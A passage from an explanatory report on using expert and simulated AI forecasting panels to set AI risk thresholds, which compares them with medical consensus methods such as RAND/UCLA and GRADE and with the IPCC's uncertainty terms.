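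The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They also needed to know which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two of the three benchmarks fell below zero. Lorenz and Fritz count this in the panels' favour, since a good estimator should do worse with less evidence. But it also means the panels did well when they could compare a known product with its competitors. A regulator asking how many gangs would attack hospitals with next year's AI cannot give a panel such close comparisons.

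They then compared simulated panels with three human ones. Two were SaferAI's ransomware panel and its earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which experts estimated the chance that attackers with AI would succeed in developing malware. The third had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities. They differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. A threshold for future AI depends on both kinds of estimate.

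Lorenz and Fritz rightly treat agreement between a language model and human experts as supporting evidence only. The model learns from the same threat reports and research papers that experts read. If those reports overstate the number of ransomware gangs, the model and the experts will probably both overstate it, so their agreement may look reassuring even though the estimate is wrong.

Disagreement turned out to be more useful. When the simulated panels gave systematically different answers to one of the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz read the panels' reasons and found that the question was ambiguous. They reworded it, ran it again and got consistent estimates. This would take a human panel weeks. But researchers who look for bad wording only where panels disagree will miss the questions that mislead every panel in the same direction. (Fritz was also a co-author of the SaferAI ransomware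 study, so this was not a fully independent test.)

AI systems have caught up with professional forecasters on questions whose outcomes become known. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question between May and August 2026, which Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems (AFP, October 2026).

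Poor forecasting by AI is therefore no longer a good objection to simulated panels. The remaining doubt is that a good record on questions that resolve within months may not carry over to catastrophes that have never happened, and this applies equally to human forecasters. One clear advantage of simulated panels is that their forecasts are cheap enough for a regulator to ask the same question in 50 wordings and see how much the answer changes, which no human panel would tolerate.

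### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) chose breadth over detail in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their team, led from the University of Queensland and MIT, ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons.

The team recruited experts through direct invitations, participants' nominations, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 163 (20%) took part. Across all channels, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) finished all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues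 acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than others in their field, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These were the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe:

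| Risk | No new safeguards (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

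Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five risks were still above 10% and none was below 5%.

These figures are alarming, but they depend heavily on what "catastrophic" means. The study defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. The financial condition is much easier to meet than the others. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year. If an expert added up losses over the five years, AI would need to raise that figure by only 4% to reach $100 billion. Two experts could therefore both answer 20% when one was thinking of a modest rise in fraud and the other of a million deaths.

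The team had considered a $10 billion limit but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, because the next level down, "severe", stopped at $10 billion. A $50 billion loss, for example, did not belong to any level.

The definition also explains part of the contrast with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and superforecasters gave 0.01%. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 times as many deaths.

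Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one figure as if they were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. If each had a 10% chance, that calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two.

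### Why the study set no consensus rule for probabilities

The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with more than 60% exactly on it. They set no such rule for the probabilities, explaining that each expert gave a spread over five levels, that the usual consensus rules do not suit such spreads, and that forcing experts to choose one level would have hidden their uncertainty.

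The explanation is fair as far as it goes, but the team could have set a rule, such as requiring the middle half of the experts' figures for catastrophe to fall within ten percentage points of each other. Without such a rule, a reader may take 21.5% as the panel's shared view. The mean would be the same if every expert said 21.5% or if three-quarters said 5% and the rest said 71%. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the mean, not the range of opinions. Saeri and colleagues themselves say the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

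The main text of the study gives no figures for how far the estimates moved between rounds, although the data are public. In later rounds, each expert's questionnaire came with their earlier answers filled in. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so a stable estimate is only weak evidence that the expert reconsidered it and still agreed.

A regulator could use the study to decide which risks most need a threshold, but not to set one. The probabilities cover everything that all AI systems might do in five years, so a regulator cannot tell from them how much risk a particular model would add or which capability would add it. They also don't show which safeguards would be enough. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" efforts undefined to avoid anchoring the experts on a figure such as a share of GDP, so each expert may have imagined different policies. They chose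 10% as a convenient point of comparison and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below that line.

### Deriving a common minimum

Anterola and colleagues wanted the threshold to be a minimum standard that every developer would have to meet, with a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders could compare and audit companies. For cyber and biological risks, they start from expected harm, as SaferAI does, and add up the harm that AI contributes through each type of attack.

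They then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's own servers and less than 1 for access limited to approved customers. It can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of added harm a year, and a model would add $800 million with ordinary public access. If publishing the model doubled the harm to $1.6 billion, it would exceed the limit. A threshold based only on capabilities would not distinguish between these two releases, because the model's capabilities are the same in both.

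The cyber calculation is an illustration. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and release factors themselves, and say that a mature version should replace them with structured expert estimates, incident records and realistic tests. Only the estimate of total harm without AI, $500 billion a year, comes from outside data, and its 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. A model that made cybercrime 1% worse would add $5 billion in harm based on the first figure and $166 million based on the second. California and New York use $1 billion in damage to define a catastrophic risk, which lies between these two results, though Anterola and colleagues note that California's figure applies to a single incident and not a yearly total.

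The calculation also multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, as SaferAI's does, so small errors build up. A ten-stage attack succeeds 35% of the time if each stage succeeds 90% of the time, and 60% of the time if each stage succeeds 95% of the time. An expert who is wrong by five percentage points at every stage would therefore be wrong by a factor of 1.7 overall, not counting any error in the estimated number of attackers.

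For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence was too thin to support a number, so they used their model to list what was missing. Experts are willing to give numbers, as they did when Williams and colleagues surveyed them about epidemics. The two teams disagree about whether such answers are good enough to base a rule on. Giving no number is more honest about the evidence, but it leaves developers with the thresholds they chose for themselves.

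Automated AI research could worsen many kinds of harm without leading to a specific one, so Anterola and colleagues assessed this risk by the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm. An assessor would measure AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They argue that this test already covers the wording of the three main companies' policies. It is the most usable of their three results, because an auditor with the right data could apply it without guessing how many people faster research might harm.

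But the test has weaknesses that better data would not remove. It can detect an acceleration only after it has begun, which may be late if the worry is runaway self-improvement. A gradual acceleration could also become part of the "normal" trend if the assessor kept updating the baseline. And someone must decide how large a break from the trend is too large, which is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept.

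### Disagreement over the method itself

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend building risk models as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events whose probabilities an analyst updates as evidence arrives. SaferAI uses such networks to calculate the harm from a fixed set of attack scenarios, whereas Jackson, Raman and colleagues would use them to combine many kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, attack exercises and reports of real incidents. They worked through phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) as an example, but did not propose a single threshold.

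In their workshop report on risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues compare the two approaches without concluding that either is better. The 22 participants included people who had worked on both. According to the report, Bayesian networks become hard to compute as they grow, and it is difficult to get well-calibrated probabilities for them from specialists. A more elaborate network therefore requires more of the expert judgements that are hardest to obtain.

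The EU's Code of Practice directs developers to use "state of the art" methods to model risk but does not define them, and the workshop report finds no consensus on what they are. A company could therefore comply with the Code by using any of several methods that give very different risk estimates. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, switching from human to simulated experts could change the estimated increase in harm by more than a factor of ten.

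The report calls for independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions that can keep risk models up to date. Updating is urgent because the "best AI" in SaferAI's calculations dates from October 2025. Independence may be harder to arrange. Few people know both AI and the relevant threats, so a regulator who commissioned a second opinion might get it from some of the people who gave the first. Malcolm Murray, for example, led SaferAI's study, co-wrote the workshop report, and is listed as an author of the 272-expert study, many of whose authors served on its panel. Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, who led the workshop report and the Berkeley paper, are also listed as authors of the 272-expert study.

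## Consensus panels for clinical guidelines

Doctors often have to choose treatments that nobody has tested in patients quite like theirs. Since the 1980s, medical organisations have used expert panels to advise doctors in these cases. Researchers have checked some of these panels by repeating them with different members, and others by comparing their advice with later trials. AI risk panels have had very few such checks, so some of the best evidence on how well expert panels work comes from medicine.

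### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

In the mid-1980s, the research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients did not need, or failed to offer ones that they did. Under the method they developed, a procedure is "appropriate" if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe these steps:

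1. Researchers review the evidence and send the review to every panellist. Where there are no good trials, they include weaker studies.
2. Clinicians write a list of hypothetical patients who differ in symptoms, medical history and test results. The lists have ranged from about 200 cases for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.
3. Each panellist privately rates the procedure for each case from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the panellist cannot tell. Panellists imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital.
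4. The panel meets for a day or two. Panellists see their own ratings beside the group's, and a moderator concentrates on the cases where they differ. They can redefine a case if they find that they were picturing different patients.
5. Everyone rates the cases again, individually. Nobody has to agree.

The median of the second ratings then decides the category. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that kind of patient, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. There is one exception. If at least three of nine panellists choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9, the panel is in disagreement, and the procedure is uncertain whatever the median. Here are four invented cases:

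| Patient | Nine ratings, in order | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Appropriate |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 2 | 5 | Appropriate |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain |
| D | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Uncertain |

Patients B and C get different verdicts because one panellist chose 4 for B and 3 for C. RAND's researchers tried several other definitions of disagreement before settling on this one. The loosest counted a single rating at each end of the scale as disagreement, which would make B uncertain too. Another required both a 1 and a 9, which would make C appropriate.

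The "uncertain" label also covers both shared doubt and disagreement. Everyone on the panel is unsure about patient D, and a better study might help. Most panellists are fairly confident about patient C but hold opposite views, so the first step is to find out why they disagree.

A panel's ratings of borderline cases can be inconsistent. In 1996, a Spanish panel rated about 2,000 cases for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart by surgery or angioplasty. The organisers found 90 possible contradictions, such as a procedure rated less suitable for a patient who needed it more. In most of them, slightly different ratings from one or two panellists would have changed the category. The panel met again and agreed unanimously on corrections, almost all of which made the procedure more acceptable.

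### Three panels, the same patients

A different panel of nine experts might have given different answers. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested this for two procedures, coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy (removal of the womb). For each procedure, they randomly drew three nine-member panels, balanced by specialty, from a list of experts nominated by specialist societies, and had all three panels rate the same cases.

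The panels agreed in 94% to 96% of cases on whether coronary revascularisation was inappropriate, and in 70% to 88% of cases on whether hysterectomy was. Despite this gap, kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was almost identical for the two procedures, at 0.52 and 0.51.

Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. If two panels each picked 5% of cases at random and called them inappropriate, they would still agree on about 90% of all cases, simply because both would accept most of them. Kappa corrects for this:

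kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Two invented pairs of panels, each rating 1,000 cases, show how different levels of raw agreement can give nearly the same kappa:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cases each panel calls inappropriate | 50 | 500 |
| Cases both panels call inappropriate | 25 | 375 |
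| Observed agreement | 95% | 75% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The first pair of panels agree on 950 cases, but they agree on only 25 of the 75 cases that at least one panel calls inappropriate. Panels on AI risk could easily have the same problem. If most AI model releases are plainly harmless, two panels will agree about nearly all of them and may still disagree about most of the dangerous ones.

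Researchers usually describe a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate agreement. To measure the practical effect of differences between panels, Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases judged inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, which presumably means the strictest panel found twice as much overuse as the most lenient.

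The panels were much more reliable when judging whether a procedure was "necessary", so reliability can depend on the question even when the experts are the same. Panels rate necessity separately, and a procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it. For coronary revascularisation, kappa for detecting patients who had not received a necessary procedure was 0.83, and the share of cases judged necessary varied by only 20%.

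Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more reliable when they have solid evidence, and note that the evidence was much stronger for coronary revascularisation than for hysterectomy. This is plausible, but the study gives it little support because the kappas for overuse are nearly equal for the two procedures.

*Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle, 2001) used the same panels to estimate the method's error rates. For hysterectomy, the method caught 89% of inappropriate operations but wrongly flagged 14% of the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hysterectomies are inappropriate. The method would flag 89 of those and 126 of the other 900, for a total of 215, more than twice the true number. For coronary revascularisation, it caught only 68% of inappropriate procedures but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, so it would tend to report too few.

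These error rates come from comparing the three panels with one another, not with patient outcomes, so they would not reflect a mistake that all three made.

Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the ratings may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not by themselves determine an individual patient's care. That is awkward for AI regulation, because a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model is deciding a single case.

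### How specialists rate their own procedures

The three panels for each procedure gave different ratings even though they had the same mix of specialties. Changing the mix shifts the ratings in a predictable direction.

Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, examined a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 cases, the three vascular surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery 5.1 on average, and the other six doctors rated it 4.5. For the necessity of surgery, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. This split, which the panel's combined ratings did not show, explained why the surgeons' professional societies had issued advice more favourable to surgery than the panel's.

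Ratings from a European panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists suggest that doctors favor the procedures their own specialty performs, not just treatment in general. Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness*, found that the surgeons rated bypass surgery about 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than the cardiologists did, and angioplasty, which cardiologists perform, 0.6 to 1.2 points lower. Nationality had no such consistent effect.

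Fitch and colleagues report that, in several studies, doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by those in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Self-interest may explain this, but surgeons may also know better than anyone how well an operation works, or remember their successes more vividly. A panel made up only of surgeons cannot tell which explanation is right, so the manual recommends mixed panels.

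An AI panel would need members from different fields too, such as AI developers, biosecurity specialists and hospital managers. It would also need to publish each group's ratings separately, because a single median could hide disagreement between developers and biosecurity specialists.

The manual's advice to avoid panellists who dominate discussions or hold rigid views on the subject is harder to apply to AI. Excluding them makes for a better meeting, but in a field as divided as AI risk it could remove both the most worried experts and the most dismissive. The remaining panellists would agree more, but some of that agreement would come from how the organisers chose them.

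### GRADE: how good the evidence is, and how firm the advice

The RAND/UCLA method gives a single rating, so a 7 could reflect good trials or a confident guess. Many guideline organisations now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has separate ratings for how certain the evidence is and how strongly the panel recommends the treatment.

Panels rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a 2026 guideline on inherited disease of the aorta, evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from observational studies as low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational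 evidence if, for instance, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

A strong recommendation for or against a treatment means that all or almost all informed patients would want to follow it. A weak or conditional recommendation means that a substantial number would not, so the doctor should take time to discuss the choice with the patient.

The two ratings can come apart in either direction. Excellent trials may show that a drug's benefits barely exceed its side effects, in which case the certainty is high and the recommendation weak. The opposite combination, strong advice on weak evidence, is more worrying. GRADE discourages it except in five situations, which Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, set out with examples:

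| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A life-threatening condition, and weak evidence that a treatment helps | For the treatment | The antiviral drug oseltamivir for bird flu |
| Uncertain benefit, but good evidence of harm | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring disease of the lungs |
| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, but good evidence that one is safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy or stomach removal for an early lymphoma |
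| Good evidence that two options work equally well, and weak evidence that one is riskier or costlier | Against the riskier or costlier one | Certain newer anticoagulants in pregnancy |
| Potential catastrophic harm, on weak evidence | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, whose cancer it might spread |

The last situation is the closest to AI risk. It allows a panel to advise firmly against something without proof that it is dangerous, which is what supporters of strict AI thresholds want to do.

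Chong and colleagues say this exception applies when the benefits are modest, while Yao and colleagues call the benefits uncertain. A powerful new AI model might bring benefits that are both uncertain and very large, so it could qualify under the second description but not the first. Neither group says how likely the catastrophe has to be, so a panel would still need something like a risk threshold to know when the exception applied.

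### Strong advice on weak evidence

In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) checked how well panels follow this principle. They examined 12 guidelines from the main American heart organisations and 69 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. These organisations tell panels to use an "evidence based" approach when the evidence is good enough and a "consensus based" approach when it is not.

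Among the heart recommendations with low-quality evidence, 58% of the consensus-based ones were strong (115 of 200), compared with 38% of the evidence-based ones (117 of 304). Strong recommendations were therefore about one and a half times as common in the consensus-based group, and the odds of a strong recommendation (the number of strong recommendations divided by the number of others) were 2.1 times as high.

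For the cancer guidelines, the odds ratio was 2.9, but the percentages were close, at 32% and 27%. Most of the effect appeared only after Yao and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual guidelines, and the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 7.8). The heart result is therefore more convincing.

When panels relied on consensus, 113 of their 115 strong recommendations on heart disease with low-quality evidence favoured an intervention, as did 76 of the 92 on cancer. Evidence-based panels also tended to favour intervention, but less often.

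Yao and colleagues then found that only 66 of the 354 strong recommendations with low-quality evidence fitted one of GRADE's five exceptions. They called the rest inappropriate, which seems too harsh for some. One of their examples is advice to calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart-valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. It is hard to imagine a trial changing anyone's mind about this. GRADE has a separate category for such "good practice statements", and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for them.

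But a panel does not have to behave this way. Earlier research that Yao and colleagues cite found that, when the evidence was low-quality, 53% of World Health Organization recommendations were strong, compared with only 8% of those in UpToDate, an electronic reference for doctors. The two cover different subjects, but the people writing the advice probably also have different habits.

Panels also tend not to explain why they make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Chong and colleagues studied eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations lacked evidence of high or moderate certainty, and 18 of those had no supporting studies. Where there was some evidence, they could usually match the recommendation to one of the five exceptions, most often the one for life-threatening conditions. None of the recommendations fitted the exception for "potential catastrophic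 harm". No guideline stated which exception applied, so readers had to work out the justification themselves.

Some guidelines make it even harder to see how weak the evidence is. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2025) labels some recommendations "Clinical Consensus" in place of the certainty rating that others have, so readers can see that the experts agreed but not how little evidence they had.

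The *International Guideline on the Diagnosis, Treatment, and Monitoring of Long‐Chain Fatty Acid Oxidation Disorders* (2026) allows some strong recommendations on weaker evidence when good evidence is impossible to obtain. That is understandable for metabolic diseases with few patients. In AI policy, the same rule would cover almost every catastrophe, so a panel could make strong recommendations in either direction without good evidence.

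### Reporting what a panel did

Readers can judge a panel only if they know how it worked. Medical reports often omit how the organisers chose the panel, what counted as consensus, how many people answered each round, or what feedback they saw. ACCORD, a checklist by Gattrell and colleagues, addresses these omissions, and most of its items concern methods.

A panel could complete the whole ACCORD checklist even if its questions were bad and its members badly chosen. ACCORD is meant only for health research, but most of its items would make equal sense in a report on AI.

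Urbanelli, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, reviewed 86 Delphi studies on ear, nose and throat conditions. They rated only nine as good on avoiding bias and three as good on complete reporting. Nearly all had defined consensus, but only 26 clearly kept panellists anonymous and 16 had a rule for when to stop. Without such a rule, organisers could keep running rounds until they got the agreement they wanted.

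Urbanelli and colleagues set their own cut-offs for "good", and some of the studies may have followed better procedures than they reported. A more basic gap is that none of the 86 studies compared separate panels, 27 years after Shekelle and colleagues showed how to do it.

### When later evidence tests the panel

The best result for the RAND/UCLA method comes from a panel that met in 1984 to rate carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear blocked arteries in the neck. Only one randomised trial existed at the time, and researchers completed six more over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 kinds of patient and refuted none.

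This is impressive for a panel with so little evidence. But those 44 kinds made up only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and the trials did not establish whether the panel was right about the others.

Later evidence on criteria for a heart test is less favorable. Mohareb, Qiu and colleagues (2015), in *Validation of the Appropriate Use Criteria for Coronary Angiography*, used records from 18 hospitals in Ontario to check published criteria for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. According to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, the study covered 48,336 patients. About a third of those whose angiography the criteria rated "uncertain" or "inappropriate" had blocked arteries. A doctor who followed the criteria strictly might have missed these blockages. However, finding a blockage does not prove that the patient benefited, and the study had no data on people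 who never had the test.

Trials sometimes reverse established advice. In 1992, the American College of Physicians advised all postmenopausal women to consider hormone therapy to prevent disease. Observational studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial with more than 16,000 women, reported that a common combination of hormones increased the risk of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer. Later that year, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine use of the combination to prevent chronic disease.

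Reversals like this are a minority, but advice based on opinion does not last as well as advice based on trials. Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines from one edition to the next. The heart organisations kept about 90% of those backed by several randomised trials, but only about 74% of those based on opinion, case studies or standard practice. The other 26% were not all outright errors, since some were only weakened or dropped. The figure also probably understates the problem, because mistaken opinions go uncorrected if nobody tests them.

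### What AI panels could borrow

The RAND/UCLA method would suit AI better if panels rated specific situations instead of "AI risk" in general. One situation might be a model that can guide a novice through a particular laboratory technique, is available only to approved customers, and has a stated set of safeguards. A rule for what counts as disagreement, fixed beforehand, would stop the organisers from presenting a split panel as a moderate one.

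AI panels could follow GRADE and publish two ratings, one for the evidence and one for the advice. A panel could reasonably write, "We strongly recommend delaying this release, on very low-certainty evidence, because the possible harm is catastrophic." Readers could then see how certain the evidence is and which exception the panel relies on, and critics could challenge either part.

A body that sets AI thresholds could also appoint two or three panels at once, as Shekelle and colleagues did, and publish how much their thresholds differ. But the small pool of AI risk experts would make it hard to keep the panels independent. Randomly splitting an existing panel's answers would be cheaper but less informative, because members who have seen the same feedback or heard the same discussion are no longer independent.

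GRADE's certainty scale would be less helpful. Evidence about AI catastrophes would nearly always rate low or very low, so the scale would hardly distinguish one threshold from another. The exception for catastrophic harm, which is supposed to be rare in medicine, might then apply to most of an AI panel's decisions.

The biggest difference from AI risk thresholds is that researchers can often test a clinical recommendation later in a trial. If a panel is wrong about hormone therapy, researchers can compare thousands of women who take it with thousands who do not, and the next guideline can change. Yao and colleagues worry that strong recommendations discourage such trials, because doctors become reluctant to withhold a treatment that a guideline firmly supports.

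AI researchers can run trials on some of the steps that lead to harm, as the study of novices in a virus laboratory did, but they cannot expose some countries to an engineered epidemic and use others as a control group. Even where a trial is possible, it may take too long. The evidence that supported the 1984 panel on neck surgery took up to 14 years to arrive, and surgeons were still performing the same operation. If an AI panel had to wait that long, the models it had judged would be long out of use.

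## How the IPCC expresses uncertainty and places risk levels

Climate scientists cannot run controlled trials on the largest risks they study either, because there is no second Earth to compare with, but governments still want to know how dangerous further warming would be. In 1988, two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which recruits volunteer researchers to assess the published evidence every five to eight years. Its reports use standard terms for uncertainty and a diagram showing the temperatures at which risks become serious. A panel on AI risk would need similar tools, and researchers have studied how well the IPCC's tools work.

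### Evidence, agreement, confidence and likelihood

The IPCC's current terms for uncertainty date from 2010, when *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out how authors should describe their findings. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement among researchers as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

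Authors then combine these two judgements into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but there is no formula, and two teams could reasonably turn "robust evidence, medium agreement" into different levels. Confidence is also not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%.

For probabilities, authors use a separate likelihood scale:

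| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so an author who writes "likely" may mean anything from two-thirds to near certainty. Authors may use "about as likely as not" only when they have reason to think the chance is roughly even, not when they don't know the chance. On a RAND/UCLA medical panel, by contrast, a rating of 5 can mean either a roughly even balance or that the panelist doesn't know.

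How much authors may claim depends on what they know. If they know only whether something will rise or fall, or only its order of magnitude, they can give a confidence level but no probability. They can give a probability if data, models or expert judgement support one, and they should normally have high or very high confidence in it. If the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or impossible to measure, they should describe the evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, low agreement", without assigning a confidence level, and explain what the outcome depends on.

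That rule would cover many claims about AI catastrophe. It prevents a panel from giving a number that conceals how little it knows, but a regulator needs a number to apply a risk threshold.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them. Authors should also leave a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence for each finding, and describe unlikely but severe outcomes as well as expected ones.

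The note was partly a response to criticism. The IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, attached numbers to its confidence levels, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, examined how authors had used these levels. According to the statistics website Understanding Uncertainty, the council objected to "high confidence" in vague or weakly supported statements, such as one that crop yields in Africa might fall by up to 50%. A fall of 2% would also fit that statement, so being confident in it means very little. The 2010 note removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

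### An AI claim in IPCC language

"AI could soon help amateurs make dangerous viruses" is the kind of vague claim these terms are supposed to improve. It does not specify which AI, how much help, or how soon. Using the virology test and the laboratory trial described earlier, an IPCC-style author might replace it with three findings (the ratings are only illustrative):

- By April 2025, a leading AI model had matched expert virologists on a written test of practical laboratory problems (*medium evidence, high agreement; high confidence*).
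- AI models from mid-2025 gave novices little or no help in completing laboratory tasks over eight weeks (*limited evidence, medium agreement; low confidence*).
- The effect of future models on the yearly chance of an epidemic depends on their skill, on safeguards, and on how many people want to cause one (*limited evidence, low agreement*).

The new version separates researchers' measurements from the harms they fear. The finding about epidemics has no confidence level because nobody knows much about how better laboratory advice would lead to attacks. The description is honest, but a regulator who tolerates a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic could not use it to tell whether a model exceeds that limit.

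The author could add a probability from a survey, such as the median of 0.3% a year that biosecurity experts gave. But the likelihood scale would hide most of the experts' disagreement. An expert who said 0.005% and one who said 0.9% would both call the epidemic "exceptionally unlikely", although one estimate is 180 times the other. The scale suits questions such as whether heatwaves will become more common. AI risk thresholds concern much smaller probabilities, so a panel would need to add categories at the bottom or, more simply, give the numbers.

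The rewritten claim also leaves some judgements open. Another author might rate a single trial with 153 participants as "medium evidence", which could raise the confidence level. None of these terms determine how great a chance of an epidemic a country should accept.

### What readers think the words mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how well readers understand the likelihood terms. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 IPCC report, a few of them altered, and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, and some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term. These were the median answers:

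| Term | IPCC's meaning | Readers without printed ranges | Readers with printed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

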